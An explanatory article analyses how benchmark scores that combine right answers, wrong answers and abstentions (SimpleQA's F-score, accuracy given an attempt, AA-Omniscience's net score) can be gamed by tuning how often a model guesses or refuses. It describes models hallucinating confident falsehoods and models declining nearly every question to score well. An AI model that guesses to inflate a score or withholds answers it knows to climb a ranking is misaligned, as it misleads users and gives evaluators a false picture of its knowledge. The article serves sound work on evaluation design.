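# Leaderboard scores that combine accuracy with abstention, and how they can be gamed

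## Three outcomes instead of two: the counts behind every score

A question-answering benchmark is a fixed set of questions with known answers. Developers put the questions to a language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, and a leaderboard ranks models by their results. Most benchmarks count only right answers. Some also count replies such as "I don't know", and combine right answers, wrong answers and refusals into one score. They usually do this because of hallucination, which is when a model confidently states a plausible falsehood. A model can avoid hallucinating by declining to answer, so it seems fair to penalize a refusal less than a wrong answer, but it is hard to decide how much less. Depending on the formula, a developer may be able to raise the score by making the model refuse more, or guess more, without adding to its knowledge.

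When only right answers count, a guess never scores lower than abstaining. "I don't know" always scores zero, while a guess scores one point if right and zero if wrong. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) prove in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* that, whatever a test-taker believes, at least one guess has a higher expected score than abstaining, provided that a right answer exists and the possible answers are finite in number. Under those conditions, at least one answer must have a nonzero chance of being right. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a blog post on the same research, gives the example of a birthday the model doesn't know. A model that names a random date is right about once in 365 tries. Over 10,000 such questions, it would score about 27 points and make more than 9,900 false statements, yet still rank above a model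 that always answered "I don't know".

Most of the field scores models this way. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), the preprint of the same study, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues found that nine of ten widely used benchmarks gave no credit for "I don't know". The exception, WildBench, gave partial credit, but it could still score "I don't know" below a passable answer that contained a hallucination.

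### SimpleQA's three grades

*Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) introduced SimpleQA, OpenAI's set of 4,326 short factual questions. Each has a single answer that two people agreed on independently. To make the set hard, the question writers kept only questions that at least one of four OpenAI models had got wrong. A language model compares each reply with the reference answer and marks it correct, incorrect or not attempted.

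They illustrate the grades by asking which Dutch player scored from open play against Argentina at the 2022 men's World Cup. The answer is Wout Weghorst. A reply that names him is correct, with or without the minutes of his goals. "Virgil van Dijk" is incorrect. So is a reply that names both men, even if it expresses doubt about van Dijk, because a hedge does not cancel a false statement. "I don't know the answer to that question" and advice to look the match up online both count as not attempted. Wei and colleagues read 300 graded replies by hand, a hundred for each grade, and disagreed with the grader on two, though people dispute where the lines between the grades should be. The questions have attracted more criticism. In *SimpleQA Verified*, Haas, Yona and colleagues (2025) found wrong labels and near-duplicates in the set and cut it to 1,000 questions.

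Dividing the number of replies with each grade by the number of questions gives three rates: c for correct, w for wrong and a for abstained. They sum to 1, unless the grader also has a category for partial answers. The attempt rate, c + w, is the share of questions the model answered. Some papers call this coverage, including *I-CALM* (2026), a study of how to get models to abstain when they are unsure.

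Wei and colleagues published these rates for eight models of 2024, and OpenAI's post adds two later ones. Five of the ten show how far apart models can lie:

| Model | Correct (c) | Wrong (w) | Abstained (a) | Attempt rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 38.2% | 60.8% | 1.0% | 99.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) | 28.9% | 36.1% | 35.0% | 65.0% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 5.1% | 19.6% | 75.3% | 24.7% |
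| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% | 99% |
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% | 48% |

A leaderboard that ranked by c alone would put o4-mini above gpt-5-thinking-mini. Per hundred questions, o4-mini, the older model, gives two more right answers but 49 more wrong ones, so few users would prefer it. The choice between GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet is less clear. GPT-4o gives about nine more right answers per hundred questions and about 25 more wrong ones, and someone who can easily check an answer may well prefer GPT-4o.

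Because the three rates sum to 1, any two of them fully describe a model's result. A leaderboard ranks models by a single number, so whoever writes the scoring formula has to decide how many extra right answers make up for an extra wrong one, whether or not they state it.

### What counts as gaming

From here on, gaming means raising a model's score without the model knowing more or becoming more useful, given the relative harm of errors and abstentions that the score is meant to reflect. The definition includes usefulness because otherwise every model that abstains to avoid an error would count as gaming.

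Selective answering, which means answering only the questions one is most sure of, is often what people want. Kalai and colleagues point out that a made-up expansion of an acronym does less damage than a made-up capacity limit for a lift. *Why RAGs Hallucinate* (2026), a study of assistants that look up answers in a stock of documents, accounts for the damage by taking away four points for a wrong answer, while giving one for a right answer and zero for a refusal. An assistant with probability p of being right can expect p − 4(1 − p) points from answering, which is above zero only when p exceeds 80%. An assistant that stays silent at 70% is behaving as the evaluators intend, and its score should go up. If the assistant were a pub-quiz helper whose users lose nothing by a wrong guess, the same silence would make it less useful to them, and a higher score for it would be gaming.

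Plenty of benchmarks fall between these two cases because their makers never state a penalty for wrong answers. Wei and colleagues say the ideal model gets as many questions right as it can and does not attempt those it is not confident about, but they don't specify how confident it should be. As Kalai and colleagues note, OpenAI's guidance for its own models ranks a correct answer above no answer, and no answer above a wrong one. This ranking is not enough to decide whether a model should give an answer that has a 70% chance of being right. Kalai and colleagues conclude in the preprint that, with no stated threshold, no single model is best unless it is always right. It is hard to accuse anyone of gaming such a score because their model is a bit too cautious or a bit too bold. But holding back an answer that is certainly right is indefensible, because it makes a model worse under every set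 of penalties that fits the ranking.

### One model, five policies

The models in the table above differ in what they know as well as in how readily they answer, so their results cannot isolate the effect of either. An invented model can. Suppose it faces 1,000 questions and its true chance of being right falls into four groups:

| Chance of being right | Questions | Right, if it answers them all | Wrong, if it answers them all |
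|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 300 | 285 | 15 |
| 70% | 200 | 140 | 60 |
| 40% | 200 | 80 | 120 |
| 10% | 300 | 30 | 270 |

Its developer then picks a policy, a confidence level above which the model answers and below which it declines. Five policies cover the range:

| Policy | Correct | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer everything | 535 | 465 | 0 |
| Answer above 30% confidence | 505 | 195 | 300 |
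| Answer above 50% confidence | 425 | 75 | 500 |
| Answer above 90% confidence | 285 | 15 | 700 |
| Refuse everything | 0 | 0 | 1,000 |

These are expected counts. In a real run, chance would shift the 535 by about 11 in either direction. The model's ability is the same in all five rows, so any difference in score comes only from its abstention policy.

Read from the bottom up, the second table shows how many right and wrong answers a developer adds with each step. Of the first 300 answers, 285 are right and 15 are wrong, which almost anybody would accept. Lowering the bar from 90% to 50% adds 140 right and 60 wrong. Lowering it again to 30% adds 80 right and 120 wrong, and answering the rest adds 30 right and 270 wrong. A scoring formula determines whether each of these steps raises the score.

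*I-CALM* asks real models for their best guess after every abstention and checks whether it is right. The same check on the invented model under the 90% policy would find 250 right answers among the 700 it withheld. Under that policy, the model shows users 53% of the right answers it could give and withholds 97% of its errors. Under the 30% policy, it shows 94% of the right answers and withholds 58% of the errors. Neither pair of figures is better in itself, but both include right answers lost to refusals, which the three counts alone don't show.

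The example assumes that the model estimates its chances of being right perfectly, but real models are less accurate. When Wei and colleagues asked models to state their confidence with each answer, the percentages were consistently higher than the models' accuracy justified. The researchers also asked the same question 100 times and used the frequency of the most common answer to measure confidence. The models did better on this measure, and for o1-preview, a 2024 OpenAI model, the frequency roughly matched how often the answer was right. Since real models' estimates are imperfect, a developer who sets one to answer only when its confidence is above 90% should expect more than 15 errors in 300 answers. The idealisation is useful for comparing scores because a strange result can't be blamed on the model's poor estimates of its own accuracy.

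A second simplification is that every question has a right answer the model could in principle give. Some test sets deliberately include questions that don't. *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers* (2026), a multiple-choice benchmark on Arctic science, has items where all the substantive options are wrong and the model should abstain. Its evaluators need five counts because abstaining is correct on these items but not on answerable ones. SimpleQA excludes such items by design, so three counts are enough.

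### Five tests for a single number

Listing what a metric must do before choosing one has a precedent in work on classifiers that may decline to classify. *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* (2024) sets out five requirements for metrics in that field. One of them is monotonicity: if a system improves on one of the things a metric covers and stays the same on the other, the metric has to improve. A leaderboard number that combines accuracy with abstention needs tests more closely fitted to guessing and refusing:

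1. Refusing everything should not beat a useful model.
2. Answering a handful of questions should not score near the top.
3. Withholding an answer known to be right should never help.
4. Adding a guess below the intended confidence should never help in expectation.
5. The break-even confidence should be the same for every model.

In the first, "useful" has to mean useful when errors do as much harm as the score is supposed to reflect. Kalai and colleagues told four frontier models, Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5, how heavily SimpleQA errors would count against them. With a penalty of three or nine points per error, all four scored below zero, so a model that refused every question would have beaten them. This isn't a fault in the score, because a user for whom errors were really that harmful would have done better without the models. It would be a fault if the score were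 supposed to treat an error as about as harmful as a right answer is valuable, but a model that refused every question still beat the 90% policy's 285 right and 15 wrong answers.

The test about a handful of questions guards against a model that answers only the ten questions out of 1,000 it is most confident about and gets all ten right. *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers* reports accuracy on the questions a model answers and advises reading it alongside the abstention rate. That advice is sound for a table that shows both figures, but readers can't follow it when a ranking shows only one number.

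A score that rewards withholding a right answer is broken, whatever its makers intended, because no ordering of the outcomes justifies doing so. The test for low-confidence guesses, however, depends on what the makers intended. If *Why RAGs Hallucinate* sets the confidence threshold at 80%, a guess made with 70% confidence should lower the expected score, but the same guess should raise it under a score with a 50% threshold.

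The break-even confidence is the probability of being right above which one more answer raises the expected score. For any score that adds up fixed points per question it is easy to find. Write R_c, R_w and R_a for the points given to a correct answer, a wrong answer and an abstention. Answering with probability p of being right earns p·R_c + (1 − p)·R_w on average, abstaining earns R_a, and the two are equal at

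p* = (R_a − R_w) / (R_c − R_w).

With points of 1, −1 and 0, this comes to 50%. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) adds that two leaderboards with different points rank models identically if they have the same p*. As long as a wrong answer never earns more than an abstention, and an abstention earns less than a correct answer, any three rewards produce the same ranking as 1 for correct, 0 for wrong and p* for abstaining.

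That formula doesn't depend on the model, so a score of this kind has the same break-even for every model. The break-even for a ratio score can vary between models, because one more answer changes both the numerator and the denominator, and the effect can depend on how the model did on all the other questions. A guess with a 40% chance of being right might then raise a weak model's score and lower a strong one's, even though a wrong answer from either model misleads the user equally.

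Plain accuracy does better on these tests than its reputation suggests. The five policies score 53.5%, 50.5%, 42.5%, 28.5% and zero. Refusing every question comes last, answering only a handful scores close to zero, and withholding a right answer always lowers the score. Accuracy fails only on low-confidence guesses, which it does nothing to discourage because the break-even confidence is zero for every model. Answering the 300 questions on which the model has a 10% chance of being right adds three percentage points to its score and 270 wrong answers to its output.

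## Accuracy on attempted questions, and the F-score built on it

Accuracy given an attempt avoids favouring blind guesses by leaving out the questions a model declines. It is the number of right answers divided by the number of questions the model answered, or c / (c + w), and it helps anyone who has an answer from the model and wants to know how far to trust it. On SimpleQA, GPT-4o got more questions right than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but on attempted questions alone Claude was right 44.5% of the time and GPT-4o 38.6%. The table in Wei and colleagues' paper lists 38.0% for GPT-4o, which must be a slip, because the model scored 38.2% on all questions and leaving out abstentions can't lower accuracy.

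Ranking models by accuracy on attempted questions can reward them for withholding answers that are probably right. Suppose a model has answered M questions and got C of them right. If it answers one more, with probability p of being right, its expected score goes from C / M to (C + p) / (M + 1). This is an increase only if p is greater than C / M, so the break-even confidence is the model's current score. A model that is right on 85% of its attempts lowers its expected score by giving an answer it is 80% sure of, and raises it by withdrawing its least certain answer. Each withdrawal also raises the break-even confidence for the remaining answers, so a developer can repeat the step until the model answers only the question it is surest of.

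The invented model scores 53.5% if it answers everything, 72.1% if it answers only when its confidence is above 30%, 85% with a threshold of 50% and 95% with a threshold of 90%. When the score rises from 85% to 95%, its users lose 140 right answers and avoid 60 wrong ones. The model has the same confidence on its 300 best questions, so the developer could have it answer any ten of them and still expect a score of 95%, with about a 60% chance that it gets all ten right and scores 100%.

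If a model declines every question, its score is zero divided by zero, so the leaderboard needs a convention for this case. Scoring it as 100%, because the model made no errors, would put a model that never answers at the top. Scoring it as zero or leaving the model out of the ranking avoids this, but the model can then reach first place by answering one easy question correctly and declining the rest.

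Declining a few more questions could change a model's place in a real ranking. In 2025 Haas and colleagues ran 13 models on SimpleQA Verified, their corrected set of 1,000 questions. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 attempted only 355 of them and came ninth on accuracy. It got 192 of those attempts right, so its accuracy given an attempt was 54.1%, second only to the 55.9% of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. If it had declined another 20 questions, each with a 20% chance of being right, its expected score would have been 188 out of 335, or 56.1%, which would have put it first.

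### The F-score

Wei and colleagues wanted a single number, even an imperfect one, so they combined accuracy on attempted questions with accuracy on all questions, which a model can't raise by declining to answer. They used the harmonic mean, which is 2 divided by the sum of the two numbers' reciprocals and lies closer to the smaller number than an ordinary average does. Search engine researchers call this formula the F-score and use it to combine precision (the share of returned results that are relevant) with recall (the share of relevant results that are returned). Wei and colleagues describe their two measures as similar, but not identical, to precision and recall.

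Written in terms of the rates, the formula simplifies:

F = 2 / (1/c + (c + w)/c) = 2c / (1 + c + w).

The F-score keeps a model from scoring well by answering only a handful of questions. A model that answers ten questions out of 1,000, all correctly, has a correct fraction of c = 0.01 and a wrong fraction of w = 0, so its F-score is about 2%. A model that refuses every question scores zero.

If a model attempts M of N questions and gets C right, its F-score is 2C / (N + M). One more answer adds one to the denominator whether it is right or wrong, so answering with confidence p gives an expected score of 2(C + p) / (N + M + 1). This is an improvement only if p is greater than C / (N + M), so the break-even confidence is half of F. A model with an F-score of 50% therefore raises its expected score by guessing at 26% confidence, although such a guess is wrong about three times in four.

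| Policy | Accuracy | Accuracy given an attempt | F-score | Break-even under F |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer everything | 53.5% | 53.5% | 53.5% | 26.8% |
| Answer above 30% confidence | 50.5% | 72.1% | 59.4% | 29.7% |
| Answer above 50% confidence | 42.5% | 85.0% | 56.7% | 28.3% |
| Answer above 90% confidence | 28.5% | 95.0% | 43.8% | 21.9% |
| Refuse everything | 0% | undefined | 0% | 0% |

Of the five policies, answering above 30% confidence gives the invented model its highest F-score. Under the 50% policy, the break-even confidence is 28.3%, so also answering the 200 questions at 40% confidence raises the score. The break-even then becomes 29.7%, so answering the 300 questions at 10% confidence would lower it. A developer whose model answers everything can gain about six points by teaching it to decline those 300, and few users would complain. Moving from the 50% policy to the 30%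 policy is more doubtful. It raises the F-score by 2.7 points, but gives users 80 more right answers and 120 more wrong ones. Anyone who thinks an error does as much harm as a right answer does good would consider the model worse, despite its higher score.

A guess raises a model's F-score, on average, if its chance of being right is more than half the model's current score, so the threshold is lowest for the weakest models. On SimpleQA Verified, a guess with a 20% chance of being right would have raised Claude Opus 4's F-score of 28.3% and lowered Gemini 2.5 Pro's 55.6%, though it would be equally likely to mislead a user in either case.

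All results with the same F-score satisfy (2 − F)c − Fw = F, so at a given score one extra right answer offsets (2 − F) / F extra wrong ones. That is three wrong answers at an F-score of 50%, nearly six at 30%, and nineteen at 10%. Wei and colleagues give an example without stating this trade-off. A model that always answers and is right 30% of the time scores 30%, and a model that is right on 80% of its attempts needs only 19% of all questions right to match it. Per hundred questions, the first model gets 30 right and 70 wrong, while the second gets 19 right and about five wrong.

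In a starker case from the same results, GPT-4o-mini got 8.6% of SimpleQA right and 90.5% wrong, while Claude 3 Haiku got 5.1% right and 19.6% wrong. GPT-4o-mini has the higher F-score, 8.6% against 8.2%. It gave three or four more right answers per hundred questions and 71 more wrong ones, but at scores this low one right answer offsets about 23 errors in the F-score. It is hard to think of a use for which GPT-4o-mini would be the better choice, unless checking an answer takes almost no effort.

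The F-score also cannot show that a model is worse than no model. A model that gets one answer right and 999 wrong has an F-score of 0.1%, which is still higher than the score for refusing every question. Refusing every question never scores higher than answering, even for users who would be best served by a model that refused.

### The authors' own warning about guessing

Wei and colleagues knew that the F-score can reward guessing, and they thank Adam Kalai, who later led OpenAI's work on why models hallucinate, for pointing this out. In the main text they warn that the score rewards a model with a performance under 50% for guessing whenever it thinks its answer is at least 50% likely to be right. In an appendix they drop the condition on performance and show that giving an answer that is more than 50% likely to be right raises the expected F-score, whatever the counts.

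The claim is correct, but it understates the problem. The paper's proof assumes a guess has a one-half chance of being right and checks that the score goes up. In fact, a guess raises the score whenever its chance of being right is more than half the model's current F-score. Since no F-score exceeds 100%, this threshold never exceeds 50%, which is why the paper's result holds for every model. For any model that makes mistakes or abstains, though, the threshold is below 50%. The highest F-score in the paper's results was 44.8%, for o1-preview, so even that model would have gained from guesses at 23% confidence. For Claude 3 Haiku, 5% would have been enough.

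The F-score is flawed because it favours answering even when the model is far less than 50% sure, and because the confidence above which it favours answering changes with the model's ability. Encouraging answers whenever the model is more than 50% sure would not be a flaw to someone who weighs an error and a right answer equally. Wei and colleagues suggest closing this loophole by subtracting a fixed penalty for each wrong answer, though they admit that the size of the penalty is somewhat arbitrary. They still report the F-score in their own results table.

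### Two OpenAI models under three scores

The pair of models in OpenAI's post on hallucination shows where the choice of score changes the ranking. Kalai and colleagues report there that gpt-5-thinking-mini got 26% of SimpleQA wrong and o4-mini 75%. Together with the models' accuracy, those error rates give the other two scores:

| Model | Accuracy | Accuracy given an attempt | F-score |
|---|---|---|---|
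| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 45.8% | 29.7% |
| o4-mini | 24% | 24.2% | 24.1% |

o4-mini scores two points higher on accuracy, but more than 21 points lower on accuracy given an attempt and five to six points lower on the F-score. OpenAI published whole percentages, so the derived figures could be off by about a point, which isn't enough to change which model scores higher on any of the three measures.

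The two-point difference in accuracy is weak evidence about what the models know. If gpt-5-thinking-mini had guessed at the 52 of every 100 questions it declined, it would have needed only two right answers, about 4% of those guesses, to match o4-mini. Kalai and colleagues (2026), who call the model GPT-5-mini, report that it becomes more accurate than o4-mini when the prompt states how the evaluators will score errors.

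The F-score ranks the more cautious model higher, as most users would, but gpt-5-thinking-mini could still have raised its score by being less cautious. On average, an extra answer raises the F-score if its chance of being right is more than half the current score, and half of 29.7% is just under 15%. Suppose the model had answered ten more questions per hundred, each with a 25% chance of being right. It would have added 2.5 right answers and 7.5 wrong ones, on average. Its F-score would have risen to 31.0%, while its accuracy given an attempt would have fallen to 42.2%. A developer who wants to climb a leaderboard therefore has to know which of the two figures determines the ranking.

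### SimpleQA Verified

Haas and colleagues, who work at Google DeepMind and Google Research, cut SimpleQA from 4,326 questions to 1,000 in stages. They first removed questions until no two shared a source document, which left 3,095. Then they took out near-duplicates; the original set had 119 questions about the founding dates of Colombian municipalities. They also dropped questions whose source sites restrict how AI companies use their content, evened out the topics and types of answer, and checked the answer key against other sources. Finally, they discarded the easiest remaining questions to reach 1,000. The earlier steps had made the set easier, and the final cut nearly offset that. Gemini 2.5 Pro's F-score rose from 55.1% on the original questions to 58.4% just before the final cut, then fell to 55.6% on the finished set.

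They also changed the grader's instructions. A numerical answer now counts as right if it falls within a range given in the answer key. A reply that lists several candidates without settling on one now counts as not attempted rather than incorrect. This makes the F-score slightly more lenient towards such replies, because a wrong answer increases the attempt rate in the denominator and an abstention does not.

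Haas and colleagues kept the F-score. They state that they use the grading scheme and metrics of Wei and colleagues, but they don't argue for the choice or address the warning about guessing. Keeping the formula made scores on the two sets of questions comparable. The models they tested scored almost the same on both sets on average, but GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 scored between 3.5 and 4.4 points lower on theirs than on the original. GPT-4o's drop may come partly from how they selected the questions, since they favoured ones that GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet had all got wrong.

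Six of the 13 results from 2025 show how much the order depends on the metric:

| Model | Attempt rate | Accuracy | Accuracy given an attempt | F-score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 98.9% | 55.3% | 55.9% | 55.6% |
| GPT-5 | 94.6% | 50.9% | 53.8% | 52.3% |
| o3 | 99.3% | 51.6% | 52.0% | 51.9% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 35.5% | 19.2% | 54.1% | 28.3% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 40.4% | 17.3% | 42.8% | 24.6% |
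| o4-mini | 96.5% | 23.0% | 23.8% | 23.4% |

Gemini 2.5 Pro led on all three scores. GPT-5 and o3 swapped places between accuracy and the F-score because GPT-5 declined about one question in twenty, though the gaps are so small that they could be due to chance. GPT-5 Mini again beat o4-mini on the F-score, this time by only 1.2 points. Per hundred questions, o4-mini gave 5.7 more right answers than GPT-5 Mini and 50 more wrong ones. If it had given just over seven more right answers than GPT-5 Mini, it would have had the higher F-score despite its errors.

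Claude Opus 4's rank varies more than any other model's. It comes second on accuracy given an attempt, seventh on the F-score and ninth on accuracy. Much of the reason it ranks seventh on the F-score is how often it declined to answer. If it had guessed on every question it declined and been right a quarter of the time, its F-score would have been about 35%, enough for fifth place, but it would also have given 484 more wrong answers. The F-score therefore underrates how much Claude Opus 4 knows. It also underrates the model's reliability, since few other models were right as often when they answered.

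These results are now out of date. By December 2025 Google DeepMind (2025) reported an accuracy of 72.1% for Gemini 3 Pro, up from 54.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. A comparison that DeepSeek published with V4 Pro in 2026 also uses the share of questions answered correctly at the first try. It lists Gemini 3.1 Pro at 75.6%, DeepSeek V4 Pro at 57.9%, Claude Opus 4.6 at 46.2% and GPT-5.4 at 45.3%, with the Chinese models GLM-5.1 and Kimi K2.6 below 40%. Epoch AI, a research institute that runs the benchmark independently, also prefers accuracy because it is easier to interpret. Kalai and colleagues note that accuracy is often the headline figure for the original SimpleQA too, although it was not intended to be.

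Accuracy sets lower and upper limits on a model's F-score. The F-score equals the model's accuracy, c, if it never abstains, and 2c / (1 + c) if it abstains instead of ever being wrong. Gemini 3.1 Pro's F-score is therefore at least 75.6%. DeepSeek V4 Pro's can't exceed 73.3%, and the limits for the other four are lower still, so Gemini 3.1 Pro leads those six models on both accuracy and F-score. It may not lead the models released since. Accuracy alone doesn't determine which model has the second-highest F-score. If Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 declined most of the questions they didn't get right, their F-scores could be as high as 63.2% and 62.4%. Either would beat DeepSeek V4 Pro's F-score if that model never abstained.

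## Scores that subtract points for wrong answers

A net score is the number of right answers minus a fixed penalty for each wrong one, with abstentions worth nothing. Wei and colleagues suggested it to stop the F-score from rewarding guesses. If c and w are the shares of questions answered right and wrong, and the penalty is k points, the score is c − kw per question, or 100(c − kw) per hundred questions.

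An answer with probability p of being right gains one point with probability p and loses k points with probability 1 − p. On average it adds p − k(1 − p), which is positive only if

p > k / (1 + k).

The break-even confidence here, unlike the F-score's, doesn't depend on the model's other results. With a one-point penalty, a guess at 40% confidence loses 0.2 points on average for the best and worst models alike.

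The break-even confidence is 33% with a penalty of half a point, 50% with one point, 75% with three points and 90% with nine points. An evaluator who has chosen a threshold t can calculate the penalty as k = t / (1 − t). An 80% threshold requires a penalty of four points, as used in *Why RAGs Hallucinate*, and a 99% threshold requires 99 points.

The idea is much older than language models, and some multiple-choice exams use it. If each question has five options and a wrong answer loses a quarter of a point, a candidate who guesses at random gains nothing on average, because the break-even confidence is 20%, the same as the chance of guessing correctly. In 1970 C. K. Chow derived a similar rule for machine pattern recognition. A system should decline to classify a case when the probability of the most likely label is below a threshold set by the penalties for errors and rejections.

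An exam penalty only has to make blind guessing worthless. When a question asks for a name or a number in free text, a blind guess is almost never right, so a very small penalty would be enough. Justifying a larger one requires a judgement about how much harm an error does.

The invented model shows how much depends on that judgement. These are its scores per hundred questions at four penalties:

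| Policy | Penalty 0.5 | Penalty 1 | Penalty 3 | Penalty 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer everything | 30 | 7 | −86 | −365 |
| Answer above 30% confidence | 41 | 31 | −8 | −125 |
| Answer above 50% confidence | 39 | 35 | 20 | −25 |
| Answer above 90% confidence | 28 | 27 | 24 | 15 |
| Refuse everything | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

At each penalty, the best policy is to answer the questions on which the model's chance of being right is above the break-even confidence and decline the others. The best policy is the same for penalties of three and nine because the model has no questions on which that chance is between 70% and 95%. Refusing everything becomes the best policy only when the penalty exceeds 19, because even an answer with a 95% chance of being right then loses points on average.

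A model that judges its own chances accurately should never expect a score below zero, since it can always decline to answer and score zero. A clearly negative score therefore means the model answered questions it should have declined, at least if the penalty reflects how much harm an error really does.

A net score easily passes three of the five tests set out earlier. Withholding an answer that is certainly right always loses a point, a guess below the break-even confidence always lowers the expected score, and the break-even is the same for every model. The other two tests, about refusing everything and answering only a handful of questions, are harder to judge. A model that answers ten questions in 1,000, all correctly, scores 1 out of a possible 100, which may not be low compared with other models' scores on a hard benchmark.

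### AA-Omniscience

Artificial Analysis, a company that benchmarks AI models, launched a leaderboard in November 2025 that ranks models by a net score with a penalty of one point per wrong answer. Its 6,000 questions, described in *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), cover 42 topics in six domains: business, health, law, software engineering, the humanities and social sciences, and science, engineering and mathematics. The researchers chose fields where people already use language models and where precise facts matter. The models answer from memory, without search or other tools, and the prompt states that admitting ignorance is better than giving a wrong answer.

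An automated system built on OpenAI's GPT-5 wrote the questions from authoritative sources, then revised or discarded the ambiguous ones. For example, "Which case addressed remoteness of damage in contract law?" has many possible answers, so the system narrowed it to a Privy Council case decided in 2020. Jackson and colleagues wanted questions that only an expert could answer, and they tested each one on models from several laboratories to make sure the set was hard enough. They acknowledge that using GPT-5 may have produced wording that suits OpenAI's models.

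A grader sorts the replies into correct, partially correct, incorrect and not attempted. The score, which they named the Omniscience Index, is

100 × (correct − incorrect) / all questions.

The score runs from −100 to 100. A partial answer, such as "25" when the reference answer is 24.8, counts as zero, the same as an abstention. If an answer could be partly correct, the 50% rule changes slightly, because answering raises the expected score whenever the model is more likely to be right than wrong, even if neither probability reaches one half.

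At launch, only three of the 36 models scored above zero. Artificial Analysis' launch announcement, *AA-Omniscience* (2025), lists Anthropic's Claude 4.1 Opus first with 4.8, followed by OpenAI's GPT-5.1 and xAI's Grok 4. A different sample of 6,000 questions would shift a score like Claude's by about one point, so its small margin above zero was probably real.

Jackson and colleagues give enough figures for four of the models to work out how often each was wrong, and what it would have scored with half the penalty:

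| Model | Right | Wrong | Score at penalty 1 | Score at penalty 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 36% | 31% | 4.8 | 20 |
| Grok 4 | 39% | 39% | just above 0 | 19 |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 16% | 22% | about −6 | 5 |
| GPT-5 (high) | 39% | 49% | about −10 | 14 |

Grok 4 and GPT-5 had the highest accuracy, but GPT-5 finished below Claude 4.5 Haiku, a much smaller model that gave fewer than half as many right answers. Per hundred questions, GPT-5 gave about 23 more right answers than Haiku and 28 more wrong ones. With a penalty of one, the extra errors outweigh the extra right answers, but with any penalty below about 0.8, GPT-5 would have ranked above Haiku. Someone who can check answers quickly would probably choose GPT-5, while someone who can't check them might prefer Haiku or use neither model.

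### Refusing everything would have come fourth

A model that declined all 6,000 questions would have scored zero. Only three models scored higher, so it would have ranked fourth of 36, as Jackson and colleagues themselves point out.

Because the winning score on this benchmark was so low, a developer could also have reached first place with very few answers. A model that is right on 95% of its attempts gains an average of 0.9 points per answer. If it had answered 324 of the 6,000 questions with that accuracy and declined the rest, it would have scored about 4.9, just ahead of Claude 4.1 Opus. It would have answered 5% of all the questions correctly, compared with Claude's 36%.

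Jackson and colleagues reply that no model behaved this way. The lowest attempt rate was 42%, and the next lowest was 65%. The model at 42% is probably Claude 4.5 Haiku, whose right and wrong answers add up to about 38% of the questions, not counting partial answers. If so, the most cautious model on the leaderboard still scored about six points less than it would have by refusing everything.

This was a fair description of the models available in November 2025, but their developers had built them before the leaderboard existed. Six months later, Artificial Analysis' *OpenBMB has released MiniCPM5-1B (Non-reasoning), the leading 1B open-weights model* (2026) reported that MiniCPM5-1B, a small model from a Chinese laboratory, declined the vast majority of questions and scored −1. Other models with fewer than two billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that determine a model's size, scored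 between −70 and −89. By September 2026, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* leaderboard showed that MiniCPM5-1B gave wrong answers to only about 1% of the questions it failed to get right. Together with its score of −1, this means it got at most about one question in a hundred right.

Artificial Analysis defended the result, calling abstention "the more honest posture". At a penalty of one, that defence holds up when the comparison is with models of similar size. A model that scores −85 must have got at least 85% of the questions wrong and at most 7.5% right, and few people would accept that many wrong answers to get so few right ones.

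Two larger models scored lower than MiniCPM5-1B despite knowing more. On the first version of the benchmark, GPT-5 got 39% of the questions right but scored about −10, nine points below MiniCPM5-1B, which knew almost none of the answers. Artificial Analysis (2026) found that OpenBMB's larger model, MiniCPM5-2B, attempted 29% of the questions, got 8% right and scored −12, a result it attributed to abstention rather than accuracy. MiniCPM5-2B would have needed to answer fewer questions to match MiniCPM5-1B's score.

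Neither result proves that OpenBMB was trying to climb the leaderboard. A small model can answer few expert questions correctly, so a developer who wanted an honest assistant might train it to behave the same way. But Jackson and colleagues can no longer argue that no model comes close to refusing everything.

More abstention can also bring a clear improvement. Interfaze's *LFM2.5 8B A1B*, a copy of a Liquid AI model card, compares that model with its predecessor. The score rose from −78.4 to −24.7 and accuracy rose from 7.3% to 8.7%, so the share of wrong answers must have fallen from about 86% to 33%. With slightly more right answers and far fewer wrong ones, the newer model scores higher whatever the penalty for wrong answers. It still scored almost 25 points below the zero that a model would get by refusing every question.

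#### Would a smaller penalty help?

Jackson and colleagues suggest that a future version could deduct half a point for a wrong answer. A model that answers every question and gets half right would then score 25 instead of zero, while a model that refuses every question would still score zero.

Halving the penalty at launch would have pushed refusal down the ranking. GPT-5 and Claude 4.5 Haiku would have joined the three models already above zero, so refusing everything would have come sixth at best. Weaker models would still score below zero, the score for refusing everything. MiniCPM5-2B would rise only from −12 to about −2. Artificial Analysis reports that Qwen3.5 9B, a larger model with twice MiniCPM5-2B's accuracy, got 16% of the questions right and scored −53. It must therefore have got about 69% wrong, and with half the penalty it would score between −18 and −19.

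For any penalty, a model scores higher than it would by refusing every question only if the share of its attempted answers that are correct exceeds the break-even confidence. Halving the penalty from one point to half a point lowers that requirement from 50% to 33%. Only a penalty of zero removes it, and the net score is then just accuracy, which rewards guessing.

The smaller penalty also changes how models should behave. In the invented example, the best policy shifts from answering above 50% confidence to answering above 30%. The model then gives 80 more right answers and 120 more wrong ones, and gains two points per hundred questions. That is an improvement if an error really does half as much harm as a right answer does good. But if evaluators choose the penalty only to move refusal down the table, they are encouraging those 120 errors just to make the ranking look better.

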